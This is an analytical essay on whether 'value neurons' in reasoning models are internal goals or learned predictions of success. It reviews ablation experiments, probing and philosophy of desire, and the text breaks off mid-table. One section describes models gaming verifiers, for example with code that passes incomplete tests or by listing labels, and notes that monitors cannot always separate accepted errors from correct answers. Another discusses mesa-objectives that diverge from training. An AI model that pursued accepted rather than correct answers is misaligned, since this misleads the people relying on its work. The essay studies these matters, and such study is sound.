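# Value neurons in reasoning models: internal goals or learned predictions of success?

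## What are value neurons, and what is in dispute?

Value neurons are a small set of numbers inside a language model from which researchers can estimate, while the model is still working on a problem, whether it will reach the right answer. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) named them in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*. In one of their examples, a model with 14 billion parameters was solving a mathematics problem, and the estimate started high. The solution went well for about 300 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and included the essential modelling step. Between the 300th and the 400th token, the working went wrong. The estimate fell, and one internal number, the 1,517th in the model's fifth layer, dropped into a clear trough. The model finished with a wrong answer. On another problem, the estimate started low, but the same number spiked when the model reached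 the key conclusion around the 200th token, and the final answer was right. A model of this kind computes these numbers only from the text so far, so the final grade could not have caused the trough.

Xu and colleagues call the 1,517th number a dopamine neuron, after the brain cells that respond to unexpected rewards. Its activity correlates with sudden changes in the estimate, while value neurons represent the estimate itself. The dispute is over whether such signals are part of a mechanism by which the model pursues success, or whether the model has simply learned to tell how a solution is going, much as it has learned to tell French from Spanish.

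### The working vocabulary

A language model writes one token at a time. To choose the next one, it passes the text so far through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of thousands of numbers, called the hidden state, for every position in the text. Here, a neuron is one place in that list, not a biological cell or a separate part of the model.

A probe is a small, separate model that researchers train to read some quantity from the hidden state. Xu and colleagues' value probe is a two-layer network that takes the hidden state and returns a single number, its estimate of success. They kept it simple so that a good estimate would have to come from information already present in the hidden state rather than from complex processing by the probe. The value neurons are the coordinates to which the trained probe gives the most weight, and fewer than 1% of the coordinates are enough for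 the probe to make its estimate. The selection depends only on the probe's weights, not on whether or how the language model uses those coordinates.

To find that out, researchers have to intervene in the model. In ablation, they set chosen numbers to zero or another fixed value, let the model continue, and see what it can no longer do. In steering, they pick a direction in the space of hidden states, add a multiple of it at each token, and watch how the behaviour changes. *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) steered an open model, Qwen3-8B, along a direction built to track whether the model's current strategy was working. The model persisted with its approach to a maths problem when steered towards high value, and more often stopped and turned back when steered towards low value. Xu and colleagues have ablated their neurons but leave targeted steering of them to future work.

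A base model has learned to predict text and has had no further training. Developers mainly use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to turn it into a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The model attempts a problem, an automatic check accepts or rejects the result, and training makes attempts like the accepted ones more likely. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a version in which a program extracts the final answer from a marked box in the response and compares it with the known solution. The reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and the reasoning before the box is not rewarded directly. For programming tasks, the check can run the model's code instead. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, notes that RLVR applies only where someone can verify outputs objectively,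 and that even there the reward usually captures a narrow notion of quality.

The term "value neurons" has a different meaning in *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). There it refers to neurons associated with human values such as security or benevolence, which the paper takes from the Schwartz Values Survey, a standard psychology questionnaire. The paper's method, ValueLocate, gives a model descriptions of a person who holds a value and of a person who holds its opposite, then compares how often each neuron is active in the two cases. A neuron counts as value-related if the difference is more than three percentage points. These neurons are units in the feed-forward part of a layer, with their own incoming and outgoing weights, whereas those of Xu and colleagues are coordinates of the hidden state. When Su and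 colleagues amplify or suppress their units, the model's answers to everyday dilemmas lean towards a value or away from it. These findings are about what a model's text favours and do not carry over to the neurons of Xu and colleagues, which concern whether a calculation will come out right.

### State value and TD error

"Value" in the sense of this dispute is a technical term from reinforcement learning. Let the state s be the problem together with everything the model has written so far, and let r be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The state value is

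V(s) = E[r | s],

the average of r over all the ways in which the model might continue from s. Because r is either 0 or 1, this average is simply a probability: the chance that this model, from this point, will get there. One could measure it by brute force, letting the model finish the same partial solution a hundred times and counting the correct answers.

The value depends on both the model and the text. A half-finished proof may have a value of 0.9 for a strong model, which would complete it nine times in ten, but only 0.1 for a weak one. Training that changes the model therefore also changes the values, so Xu and colleagues warn that their probes may need refreshing after a substantial change.

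The temporal-difference error, or TD error, is the change in estimated value from one step to the next. At the last step the actual result takes the place of the next estimate. Take a short solution in which the value goes 0.4, 0.7, 0.2 and the answer is then wrong:

| Point in the solution | Value | TD error on the next step |
|---|---|---|
| The model has read the problem | 0.4 | 0.7 − 0.4 = +0.3 |
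| It has found a useful substitution | 0.7 | 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.5 |
| It has lost a minus sign | 0.2 | 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 |
| The check finds the answer wrong | r = 0 | |

The three errors add up to −0.4, which is r minus the starting value. This holds whatever the intermediate values are, because each one appears once with a plus and once with a minus in the sum (0.7 − 0.4) + (0.2 − 0.7) + (0 − 0.2) and cancels. The TD errors therefore divide the gap between the result and the first estimate among the steps, with the largest drop at the step where the model lost the minus sign. If the model had recovered and answered correctly, the last error would have been +0.8 and the sum +0.6.

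If the values are accurate, TD errors average out to zero over the possible continuations. From a value of 0.4, for instance, the next step might lead to 0.7 half the time and to 0.1 the other half, and the mean of those is 0.4 again. A large TD error therefore marks a point at which the solution turned out better or worse than its earlier steps gave reason to expect. (The definition that Xu and colleagues use also multiplies the next value by a discount factor. With a factor below 1, states far from the end count for less, and the value is no longer a plain probability. The example leaves this out.)

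V can mean the true probability of success, the probe's estimate of it, or whatever the language model may compute for its own use. If a probe predicts well, the hidden state contains information about the true probability. The February 2026 abstract by Xu and colleagues goes further, describing value neurons as representing "the model's internal expectation of state value". People can look at the same curves and disagree about whether the model has an expectation in any stronger sense than containing this information, and whether it acts on one.

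### Goal or prediction

On the goal reading, value neurons are part of a system that selects actions because of their expected outcomes. RLVR rewards only results, so a model should earn more reward if it keeps a running estimate of how its attempt is going and drops an approach when the estimate falls. Engineers often build a component that makes such estimates into reinforcement-learning agents, next to the part that chooses actions, so it would not be surprising if training produced something similar on its own. Interventions also suggest that the model uses the signal. Ablating a few value neurons greatly reduces a model's accuracy, and steering along the axis of Jiang and colleagues changes whether the model continues or backtracks. If part of a system measures the distance to an outcome, and the system changes course when that distance grows, "goal" seems a fair word for that outcome.

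The prediction reading holds that value neurons only estimate how likely the current reasoning is to succeed. The argument for it starts from pretraining. Internet text is full of homework, code review and argument, where a mistake is often followed by a correction or a puzzled reply. Detecting that a problem is hard, or that the last line does not follow, therefore helps a model predict such text, even if the model has no goal of getting the problem solved. Consistent with this, Xu and colleagues find many of the same value neurons in a base model and in two RLVR-trained models derived from it, far more than chance would give.

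The prediction reading is also compatible with the signal affecting behaviour. Suppose the estimate drops and the model writes "Wait". On the goal reading, it does so because turning back is expected to lead to a better result, while on the prediction reading, it may do so because words like "wait" tend to follow mistakes in its training text. The behaviour is the same in both cases, and steering very likely has the same effect. The dispute is over whether the expected result explains the choice.

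Jiang and colleagues trained models to pick a particular word from a list. After training, the value reading on that word, taken once the model had written it, was higher than before. But when they raised the value of an option in the user's message, where the choices were listed, the model did not pick that option more often. They take this to mean that the axis reflects how confident the model is in its own course, not how desirable the word is. This gives the prediction interpretation limited support, because an agent with goals might also evaluate its own courses of action and not the words in somebody else's list. The axis is also a direction through the whole hidden state of one model, found by a different method from the one that identifies value neurons, so the two need not behave alike.

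Xu and colleagues do not commit to the goal reading. Their revised paper describes coordinates that "carry information about the expected success" of the reasoning, and it lists a possible link with reward seeking among the hypotheses that still need direct tests.

### Correct, or only rewarded

"Success" is ambiguous in the prediction reading. A signal could predict that the answer will be correct or that it will earn the reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) uses separate symbols for the two. For a response y to a prompt x, c(x, y) is 1 if the response is correct, and R(x, y) is 1 if the automatic check accepts it. A response with R = 1 and c = 0 is an accepted error. The standard example is code that passes the available tests but fails on inputs that the tests omit. The paper also describes models that had to infer a general rule from labelled examples but instead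 listed the label of each example. The check accepted these responses because it tested only the labels.

So there are two state values, E[c | s] and E[R | s]. If the check never rejects a correct response, as Moya and colleagues assume for their analysis, E[R | s] equals E[c | s] plus the probability that the check accepts a wrong response. For example, a model may be halfway through writing a program, with a 0.5 chance that the finished program is correct, a 0.3 chance that it is wrong but passes the tests, and a 0.2 chance that it fails them. A predictor of correctness should then return 0.5, and a predictor of reward should return 0.8.

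On mathematics problems with a known answer, the middle case almost never arises. The check compares the final answer with the right one, so RLVR rewards correctness and the two predictors give the same value. An unsound derivation that reaches the right answer counts as a success for both. Even a probe that tracked success perfectly on such problems would not show which of the two quantities it had found. Calling the neurons part of a "reward subsystem" does not settle the question either, because the researchers train the probe on a label they supply, r, which on these problems is equally a label for correctness.

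The base model has had no RLVR, so any success-related information it holds is unlikely to be a prediction of RLVR's rewards. It more likely tracks correctness, or perhaps only whether a solution looks sound. But later training may change what the same coordinates track, and RLVR does nothing to keep them tracking correctness. Moya and colleagues show that RLVR's objective depends only on how often the check accepts responses, regardless of how many accepted responses are correct. They also prove that no monitor with access only to the training record, even a complete one, can be guaranteed to tell which accepted responses are correct.

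On the goal reading, the model could likewise be pursuing either correct answers or accepted ones. Only a model that pursued correct answers would have a reason to keep repairing a program that passes its tests but is wrong. Nobody could tell the two models apart by their scores on a maths benchmark with a reliable answer key.

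## What does switching value neurons off show?

Xu and colleagues used ablation to test whether a model needs its value neurons. In Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo, a seven-billion-parameter model trained with RLVR, they ranked a layer's coordinates by the weight the value probe gave them. They then set the top 1%, about 36 of the hidden state's 3,584 coordinates, to zero while the model worked on MATH500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems. The intact model solved 376 problems (75.2%), and it solved six when they set these coordinates to zero in layer 5.

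They repeated this in four early layers, one at a time, and compared the value neurons with equally large sets of coordinates chosen in other ways. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Layer | Value neurons | Random | Next-token probe | Weight magnitude | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0 | 77.0 | 76.4 | 74.6 | 74.8 |
| 3 | 13.6 | 73.4 | 76.8 | 61.6 | 48.2 |
| 4 | 29.4 | 73.8 | 77.4 | 75.4 | 67.0 |
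| 5 | 1.2 | 74.4 | 75.2 | 75.0 | 73.4 |

### What the controls rule out

Switching off 36 random coordinates makes no measurable difference. On 500 problems, a score near 75% has a standard error of about two points, so the small gains and losses in that column are noise. Removing 1% of a layer is therefore not enough by itself to make the model collapse.

The weight-magnitude and Wanda controls test whether value neurons are simply needed for any computation. For the weight-magnitude control, Xu and colleagues zeroed the coordinates with the largest weights in a layer's feed-forward output matrix. Wanda, a method for deciding which weights a network can do without, multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input. In layer 3, zeroing the Wanda set lowers the model's score by 27 points, so that layer evidently has very important coordinates that weren't chosen for a connection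 with reward. The contrast is clearest in layer 5, where zeroing the value neurons lowers the score by 74 points and no control lowers it by more than 1.8.

The next-token control used a second probe of the same design, trained to predict the next token instead of success. Zeroing the coordinates with the most weight in this probe left the model's performance unchanged. So a high probe weight alone does not show that a coordinate is necessary for the model's performance.

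Four more controls, all in layer 2, came from research on unusual features of language models. Massive activations are a few values far larger than the rest of the hidden state. Rogue dimensions are coordinates that dominate any measure of similarity between hidden states. Super weights are single weights on which a model depends heavily, and attention sinks are tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. Zeroing the rogue dimensions lowered MATH500 accuracy by 9.4 points, and none of the other three controls lowered it by more than 2.0. Zeroing the value neurons in the same layer lowered it by 38.2 points.

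None of these controls reproduces the large effect, but another comparison gives some reason to doubt that the damage comes from losing information about reward. Xu and colleagues normally train the value probe on TD errors, so that it learns from the change in its estimate at every token. They also trained a version on the final reward alone. Zeroing the top 1% of coordinates from that version lowered average accuracy over the four layers by 8.8 points, to 66.4%, whereas zeroing the TD version's coordinates lowered it by 54.9 points. In layer 2, zeroing the final-reward version's coordinates reduced accuracy by 0.4 points.

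Both probes are trained to estimate the chance of a correct answer. Xu and colleagues infer that TD training finds the neurons that matter more for reasoning, but the gap could also come from the TD objective itself. That objective has one term for the actual result and one for each pair of neighbouring tokens, which penalises jumps in the probe's estimate. In a solution of a thousand tokens, nearly all the terms penalise jumps. The probe may therefore favour coordinates that help keep its estimate steady, and the model may need those coordinates for reasons unrelated to success.

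### Long working and short answers

If value neurons serve reasoning specifically, switching them off should hurt performance more on problems that need several steps than on questions a model can answer largely from memory. The layer 2 experiments include a rough comparison between GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, and ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions that rely more on factual knowledge.

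| Benchmark | Intact model | Value neurons zeroed | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 75.2 | 37.0 | 38.2 |
| GSM8K | 93.0 | 52.8 | 40.2 |
| ARC | 82.2 | 66.2 | 16.0 |

Part of the difference comes from the scoring. Guessing on four-option questions gives 25%, so the model can lose only about 57 points on ARC before it does no better than chance. It lost 28% of that margin, compared with 43% of its score on GSM8K and 51% on MATH500. By this measure the model still loses more on mathematics, but by a smaller factor than in raw points.

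Answer length could explain much of the remaining difference between reasoning and recall. Suppose the ablation has a 2% chance of damaging each step, whatever the step is about, and one damaged step makes the whole answer wrong. A five-step answer would then escape damage 90% of the time (0.98⁵), and a fifty-step answer 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). Because its answers are longer, reasoning would look far more vulnerable than recall, even though the ablation affected every kind of step equally. A model can sometimes notice and correct an error, so the real decline may be less steep, but comparing recall with reasoning means little unless the answers are about equally long.

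Accuracy also doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. A model scores zero on a problem whether it reasons fluently towards a wrong answer, writes gibberish, or never puts its answer in the box where the checking program looks for it. Six correct answers out of 500 is so low that a general breakdown seems at least as likely as the loss of one ability.

### The effect on a dopamine neuron

Xu and colleagues also tested whether value neurons and dopamine neurons belong to one system. If the brain analogy holds, a signal for changes in value should depend on the signal for value. In the 14-billion-parameter model, they zeroed value neurons in earlier layers and tracked the 1,517th coordinate of layer 5, the dopamine neuron whose dips and spikes accompanied the mistakes and discoveries described at the start. The peaks and troughs in the neuron's activity curve moved. When they zeroed the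 same number of random coordinates instead, the curve kept its shape.

This ablation was much larger than the others, removing the top 20% of coordinates, or 1,024 of the 5,120 in the hidden state. By the definition Xu and colleagues use elsewhere, less than 1% of coordinates are value neurons, so most of those they zeroed here were not. Removing a random 20% does strikingly little harm by comparison, which shows that the probe's ranking picks out an unusual set. But if removing 36 coordinates is enough to stop the smaller model from doing mathematics, removing a thousand important ones could disturb almost anything in the later layers. To establish a special link, one would have to show that other neurons in layer 5, unrelated to TD errors, keep their normal patterns under the same treatment.

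The ablation could also have changed the curve more directly. Each layer of these models adds its output to the hidden state it receives, so the 1,517th coordinate in layer 5 includes whatever earlier layers added to that coordinate. If the coordinate was among the top 20% in an earlier layer, the ablation changed it even if value neurons have no influence on dopamine neurons. The published comparison also rests on the curve of a single neuron, which is suggestive but too little to support the claim that dopamine neurons in general lose their ability to predict TD errors.

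### Why damage does not identify a function

Switching off value neurons could make a model perform worse even if the model doesn't use the estimate of success that a probe reads from them, because it may need those neurons for something else. Similarly, in some cars, one fuse protects both the fuel gauge and the fuel pump. Removing it sends the gauge to zero and stops the engine, but the engine stops because the pump has lost power.

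That is possible because a coordinate of the hidden state can carry many signals. Models seem to represent more features than they have coordinates by giving each feature a direction that spans many coordinates. As a toy example, suppose one coordinate holds 2v + 3u, where v is an estimate of success and u records which quantity the problem asks for. A probe with access to other coordinates can separate v from u. Setting the coordinate to zero removes both, and without u the model will fail whether or not it used v.

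Zero can also be an abnormal value for a neuron. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama distinguish two ways in which ablation lowers performance. It removes the information a neuron supplies, and it puts the network into a state unlike any it normally enters. To separate the two effects, they ablated the same neurons with different substitute values. The intact Mistral 7B, another open language model, predicted the next token correctly 60.1% of the time. With a random half of its attention neurons ablated, it scored 51.3% when they set each neuron to its most common value, 49.7% when they used its mean, and 48.0% when they used zero. When they filled the same neurons with values from unrelated inputs, accuracy fell to between 17.9% and 27.0%.

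Setting neurons to zero worked fairly well in that experiment because most attention neurons usually have values near zero. For a minority, zero is far from the usual value. Pochinkov and colleagues chose their neurons at random and studied a different part of the network, so their figures do not apply to value neurons. Value neurons are not chosen at random, and if the selection favours coordinates whose usual value is far from zero, zeroing them will disrupt the model more than zeroing random ones, regardless of what they encode.

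Normalisation makes this worse, because setting one large coordinate of the hidden state to zero changes all the others. A Qwen model divides every coordinate by the root mean square of all of them before passing the hidden state to the next part of the model. If 3,583 coordinates have size 1 and one has size 60, the root mean square is about 1.42. Setting the large coordinate to zero lowers it to 1.00, so the next part receives every other coordinate about 42% larger than usual.

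A small error can also grow because the ablation is early in the model, in layers 2 to 5 of 28. More than twenty later layers compute with the damaged state. Later tokens also draw on the hidden states of earlier ones, and any faulty text the model generates becomes part of its input.

The size of the effect is a reason to doubt that switching off value neurons removes only the model's running estimate of success. A model that lost only that estimate might persist with a bad approach or stop without checking its answer. It should still be able to do simple arithmetic, and it should do nearly as well as before on easy problems, where the first approach usually works. But switching off the value neurons in layer 2 reduces accuracy as much on GSM8K, where the intact model gets 93% right, as on the harder MATH500.

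A defender of the goal reading could answer that the estimate guides the choice of every token, so that without it nothing works. The theory that Xu and colleagues use to motivate their search does not help with this. It describes an ideal policy by the equation

log π(a | s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ,

where π(a | s) is the probability of choosing token a in state s, Q(s, a) is the expected result after choosing it, and τ sets how random the choice is. V(s) is the same for every candidate token. It only makes the probabilities add up to one, and removing it leaves the order of the candidates unchanged. To choose well, such a policy needs to know which token is better than which, and it can know that without knowing its overall chance of success. (A model might still use V for larger decisions, such as whether to start again.)

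### Are the value neurons simply large coordinates?

A more specific worry concerns the way the value probe ranks coordinates. Each unit j in the probe's first layer computes a weighted sum of the hidden state,

z_j = Σᵢ W_ji h_i + b_j,

and the score of coordinate i is the sum of the absolute weights |W_ji| over all units j. Training changes these weights in order to reduce a loss L. By the chain rule, the gradient for each weight is

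∂L/∂W_ji = (∂L/∂z_j) · h_i.

The last factor is the coordinate's own value. Under plain gradient descent, a coordinate with a value of 50 receives updates a hundred times as large as one with a value of 0.5, all else being equal. It could therefore reach the top of the ranking regardless of what it encodes. Since zeroing a large coordinate also does more damage, size alone might explain both the selection and the collapse.

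The way Xu and colleagues trained the probe weakens this argument. They used AdamW, an optimiser that divides each weight's averaged gradient by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, so a hundredfold difference in gradient size cancels out. But the steadiness of a coordinate still matters. If it stays near 50, the direction in which it pushes its weight depends only on the probe's error. If it swings between positive and negative values, it pushes the weight back and forth, and these pushes partly cancel in the average. Coordinates with a constant offset may therefore still gain large weights, as a substitute for the constant b_j. An opposing effect is that small coordinates need larger weights than big ones to make the same difference to the output, which would raise them in the ranking. The algebra shows how size could distort the selection but does not establish that it did.

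The next-token probe provides the best evidence against the worry that large coordinates rank highly whatever a probe is learning. If they did, the two probes' top-ranked sets should have shared many coordinates. With 36 coordinates in each set, they shared less than one per layer on average. The overlap, measured as the number of shared coordinates divided by the number in at least one set, was 0.7%, against 0.5% by chance. Size alone therefore cannot determine rank.

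It is a weaker reply to the worry about the TD objective in particular. Like a random set, the next-token set has near-chance overlap with the value neurons, and zeroing it changes nothing. The next-token probe's ranking may be mostly arbitrary. If so, the lack of overlap is little evidence of how a probe with a different loss treats large or steady coordinates. The final-reward probe is the closer comparison, and zeroing its coordinates did much less damage.

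The massive-activation and rogue-dimension controls test the role of activation size more directly. Their results support Xu and colleagues, but only for layer 2, and the collapse is most severe in layers 3 and 5. If the largest activations first appear after layer 2, a control in that layer will miss them.

The overlap between the base model and its SimpleRL-Zoo descendant, which share about 16 of the 36 coordinates in their top 1%, doesn't help either. Further training may well leave the same coordinates large or steady, so selecting by size could also pick many of the same coordinates in related models.

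### From "critical" to "preliminary"

Xu and colleagues have become more cautious about these results. In the February 2026 version, they described the coordinates from TD training as "more critical to the underlying reasoning process" than those from final-reward training. In an intermediate version, they claimed that the interventions establish necessity (the model depends on the neurons), specificity (the neurons relate specifically to reward) and functional coherence (disrupting the neurons impairs the rest of the reward subsystem). In the current version, they describe the intervention experiments as offering "preliminary insights" and leave two possible confounds to future work, although the abstract and conclusion are still worded more strongly.

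The two are the size of the activations and the stability of the probe across rollouts, which are different sets of solutions sampled from the same model. The model's answers vary between attempts, and the February experiments trained the probe on a single attempt at each problem. If training on new attempts produced a different 1%, the results in the table would describe only one of many possible selections. The overlap between related models suggests that the selection is more stable than that, but it does not show how much the damage would vary.

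In the same passage, Xu and colleagues thank Nell Watson for an independent, pre-registered replication (Watson recorded the plan before collecting the results) that "improved our understanding of these results". They don't say there what Watson found, so the acknowledgement is not evidence for or against the ablation result.

Necessity has the most support of the three earlier claims, provided that it refers to the coordinates themselves. The model cannot do mathematics when they are set to zero in these layers. Specificity has much less support. The controls show that the chosen coordinates differ from several other sets, but they could still carry many things besides an estimate of success. The claim of functional coherence depends on the single curve.

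### Decodable information and used information

A probe may perfectly decode information that plays no part in the behaviour under study. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-14B on 750 problems, split equally between benchmarks for deduction, induction (generalising from cases) and abduction (choosing the best explanation). A probe of the hidden state at layer 32, just before the model began its answer, identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. The paper attributes this to differences in task format rather than a separate mode for each type of reasoning.

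But each type came from its own benchmark, with its own vocabulary and layout, and a probe for the benchmark also reached 100%. Sahoo and colleagues then subtracted from the hidden states whatever a linear model could predict from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length. Accuracy for reasoning type dropped to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

This drop is weak evidence against a genuine representation of reasoning type, because the benchmark and the reasoning type coincide exactly in their data. Subtracting one also subtracts the other, so a genuine representation would have disappeared too. They acknowledge that the control may remove real signal. The experiment does show that the original 100% could have come entirely from format.

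They also steered the model from the average hidden state for one type of reasoning towards the average for another, on at most 15 problems it had previously got wrong. The model then solved 40.0% of them, compared with an average of 31.7% for random directions of the same strength. The p-value of 0.286 means that about five of the twenty random directions did at least as well. So there is no sign that the model uses the direction to choose how to reason, though a test on so few problems could easily miss a modest effect.

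An estimate of success can similarly draw on surface features. When Xu and colleagues applied a value probe trained on MATH500 to GSM8K, it achieved an AUC of 0.692, while question length alone achieved 0.661. (AUC is the chance that a predictor ranks a random success above a random failure, so guessing gives 0.5.) Part of the probe's signal may therefore reflect only how hard a problem looks.

Unlike in the example of reasoning types, removing value neurons changes what the model can do, so the model does use these coordinates. This doesn't establish that it uses the estimate of success that a probe finds in them, because zeroing the coordinates also removes everything else they hold. Testing that would require changing the estimate while leaving the other contents alone. If the model relies on the estimate, lowering it halfway through a sound derivation should make the model backtrack without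 impairing its arithmetic or grammar. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey came closer to this test when they steered Qwen3-8B, but they did not target the coordinates that Xu and colleagues switched off.

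## What would make an internal evaluation part of a goal?

Suppose researchers lowered a model's estimate of success without disturbing anything else, and the model then dropped a sound approach and started again. The estimate would be a cause of the model's behaviour. Whether it would also be part of a goal depends on what a goal is, and the main accounts disagree. Some identify a goal with a pattern in a system's behaviour, and others with the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

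### Goals as patterns in behaviour

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Dennett (1981) argues that a system has whatever beliefs and desires we must attribute to it in order to predict it best. He distinguishes three stances for predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance uses its material and the laws of physics. The design stance assumes that it will do what its maker intended, which is how anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without opening it. The intentional stance treats it as a rational agent and predicts that it will act on the beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation. For example, we can predict that a chess computer will not take a knight if it would then lose a rook. If this strategy works reliably and in enough detail, Dennett sees no further question of whether the computer really wants to keep its rook.

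An obvious objection to the intentional stance is that it also works on a lectern, if we assume the lectern wants to stay where it is. Dennett replies that this assumption gives us no prediction we didn't already have. With animals and chess computers, the stance is often the only practical way to predict what they will do. We can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it succeeds is an objective matter.

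A reasoning model is much more like the chess computer than the lectern. Anyone who assumes that it is trying to get the right answer can predict that it will check a suspicious result and abandon a dead end, without knowing anything about its layers. On Dennett's account, this makes it easy to say that the model has a goal, and it would be just as easy if Xu and colleagues had found no value neurons. Someone who assumes only that the model writes what competent problem-solvers usually write next will also make most of the same predictions, because competent problem-solvers check their work too. Dennett accepts that two interpretations can work about equally well, and that in some cases there is no fact about exactly which beliefs and desires a person has.

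But he also considers what is inside. A thermostat's control mechanism could equally regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so very little ties its states to heat. Adding a way to see shivering people, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy fuel makes the device harder to install anywhere else, and makes it more reasonable to say that it has beliefs about the warmth of this room. Similarly, a number that rises and falls in a hidden state could, on its own, stand for confidence, ease or progress. Only its connections with the rest of the model could make it an evaluation of success.

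Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, also uses the thermostat, to show where talk of goals adds nothing. The thermostat's switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70, and this single mechanism explains everything it does, so we don't need to say that it tries to keep the room near 68. Citing a goal would explain more if several mechanisms all led to the same outcome and had little else in common. A reasoning model would be like this thermostat if it wrote "Wait" whenever its estimate fell below some threshold and made no other use of the estimate.

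### Goals as causes of choice

Most philosophers of desire look for a state that represents an outcome and leads to action because of it. The most widely held theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) is that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. Without the condition about belief, a woman who tends to stutter would count as wanting to stutter.

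Even with it, the theory counts some states as desires that are not. In an example from Dennis Stampe, a tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will cause a double fault and, out of nerves, serves that way. The thought of the outcome causes the action, and the action produces the outcome, but the player does not want to double-fault.

A language model could resemble this tennis player. In the text it learned from, one mistake often follows another, so a model that registered that its solution was going badly might continue it badly for that reason. The estimate of failure would then help to cause failure, and nobody would call that a goal. To be part of a goal, the estimate has to influence what the model writes in a way that favours success.

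Some philosophers avoid Stampe's problem by defining a desire as a state whose function is to bring about its own satisfaction. In a trained model, a signal's function would depend on its history. If RLVR strengthened the connections between the estimate and the choice of tokens because those connections led to accepted answers, the estimate has acquired the function of producing such answers. If pretraining formed the estimate to predict text and RLVR did not change its connections, it does not have that function. Xu and colleagues found that two models trained by RLVR from the same base model share more value neurons than expected by chance. Both may have inherited those neurons from the base model, but the overlap doesn't prove that or show whether RLVR changed the connections.

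A more demanding account comes from AI safety research. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because its designer, not the cap, did the searching. Training is also a search, through possible settings of a model's weights. If the resulting model runs a search of its own, the paper calls it a mesa-optimiser and the objective it uses its mesa-objective, which may differ from the objective used in training.

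Hubinger and colleagues' definition is nearly the opposite of Dennett's view, because it makes being an optimiser depend on a system's internal structure and not on its behaviour. They also define a "behavioural objective", the one a system appears to pursue, but note that even a bottle cap has one, namely behaving like a bottle cap, so having one reveals little about a system. They admit that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective, so their definition is a useful standard but not a settled one.

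Value neurons could supply only the score in such a search. In one application, Xu and colleagues use dopamine neurons as a process reward model, which scores intermediate steps, to guide a search over solutions while the reasoning model is running. The reasoning model and the search procedure fit Hubinger and colleagues' definition quite well, because together they generate candidates, score them and keep the promising ones. The reasoning model alone may not fit it, although it contains the same neurons.

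### Direction of fit

Philosophers often distinguish beliefs, which should change to fit the world, from desires, which move people to change the world to fit them. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, imagines someone who both believes and desires that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow. If the morning is overcast, the person should give up the belief but can keep the desire, and should use a weather-controlling machine if they have one.

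A value estimate looks like a belief, which should change to fit the facts. If the estimate is 0.8 and only 30 of 100 continuations succeed, the estimate is wrong and should come down to about 0.3. Nobody would want the success rate to be 80% just to make the estimate right. If anything here works like a desire, it is directed at the outcome being estimated, a correct answer.

The philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, whom Pober quotes, think this kind of consideration excludes predictive systems altogether. They argue that predictions are true or false and desires are neither, so a system that makes predictions cannot be where desires are. Pober replies with Bence Nanay's distinction between what a representation is about and how its owner uses it. The desire for sun and the belief that there is sun have the same content, which is true or false in both cases, and differ only in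 what the person should do with them. Carruthers goes further in *Pleasure and Desire*, claiming that a desire represents the value of an option, correctly or incorrectly, and contributes to a calculation of expected value. On his view, only the resulting intention and any automatic urge to act have the function of changing the world.

If Pober or Carruthers is right, value neurons can be part of a desire whether or not they are accurate, and accuracy alone does not make them part of one. Carruthers also requires pleasure or displeasure. What matters is how the model uses the neurons' estimate of success. A model that only forecasts has nothing more to do once a low estimate is accurate. A model with a goal would work on the solution until a higher estimate was justified. If a model instead raised the estimate without improving the solution, its goal would be the high estimate itself.

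### The mouse and the cheese

The training reward, the estimate of future reward, the representation of the target and the disposition to pursue it are easy to confuse because they usually agree in a successful agent. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied an agent in which some of them did not match. The agent was a 3.5-million-parameter network that steered a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5×5 squares, and reaching it earned a reward of 10.

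Mini and colleagues put the cheese elsewhere in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner diverged. The mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, and in many of the other mazes it went towards the corner. The choice was not random, since three distances, including the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse would reach the cheese.

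About halfway through the network, they found 11 channels, out of 128, that tracked the cheese. Each channel is a 16×16 grid of activations that forms a coarse map of the maze, with high values where the cheese is. To test whether the network used these maps, they replaced the maps with those from a different maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The 11% is the control needed to interpret the 40%, and zeroing value neurons has no equivalent control. Both replacements use activations that the network normally produces, and they differ mainly in what those activations imply about the cheese. The 11% also indicates that the channels carry a little information besides the cheese's location.

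They then set a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value, and the mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the corresponding part of the maze. This control weakened as the chosen place got further from the usual path to the corner. Moving the actual cheese also worked better than editing all 11 channels, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

| | Maze network | Reasoning model |
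|---|---|---|
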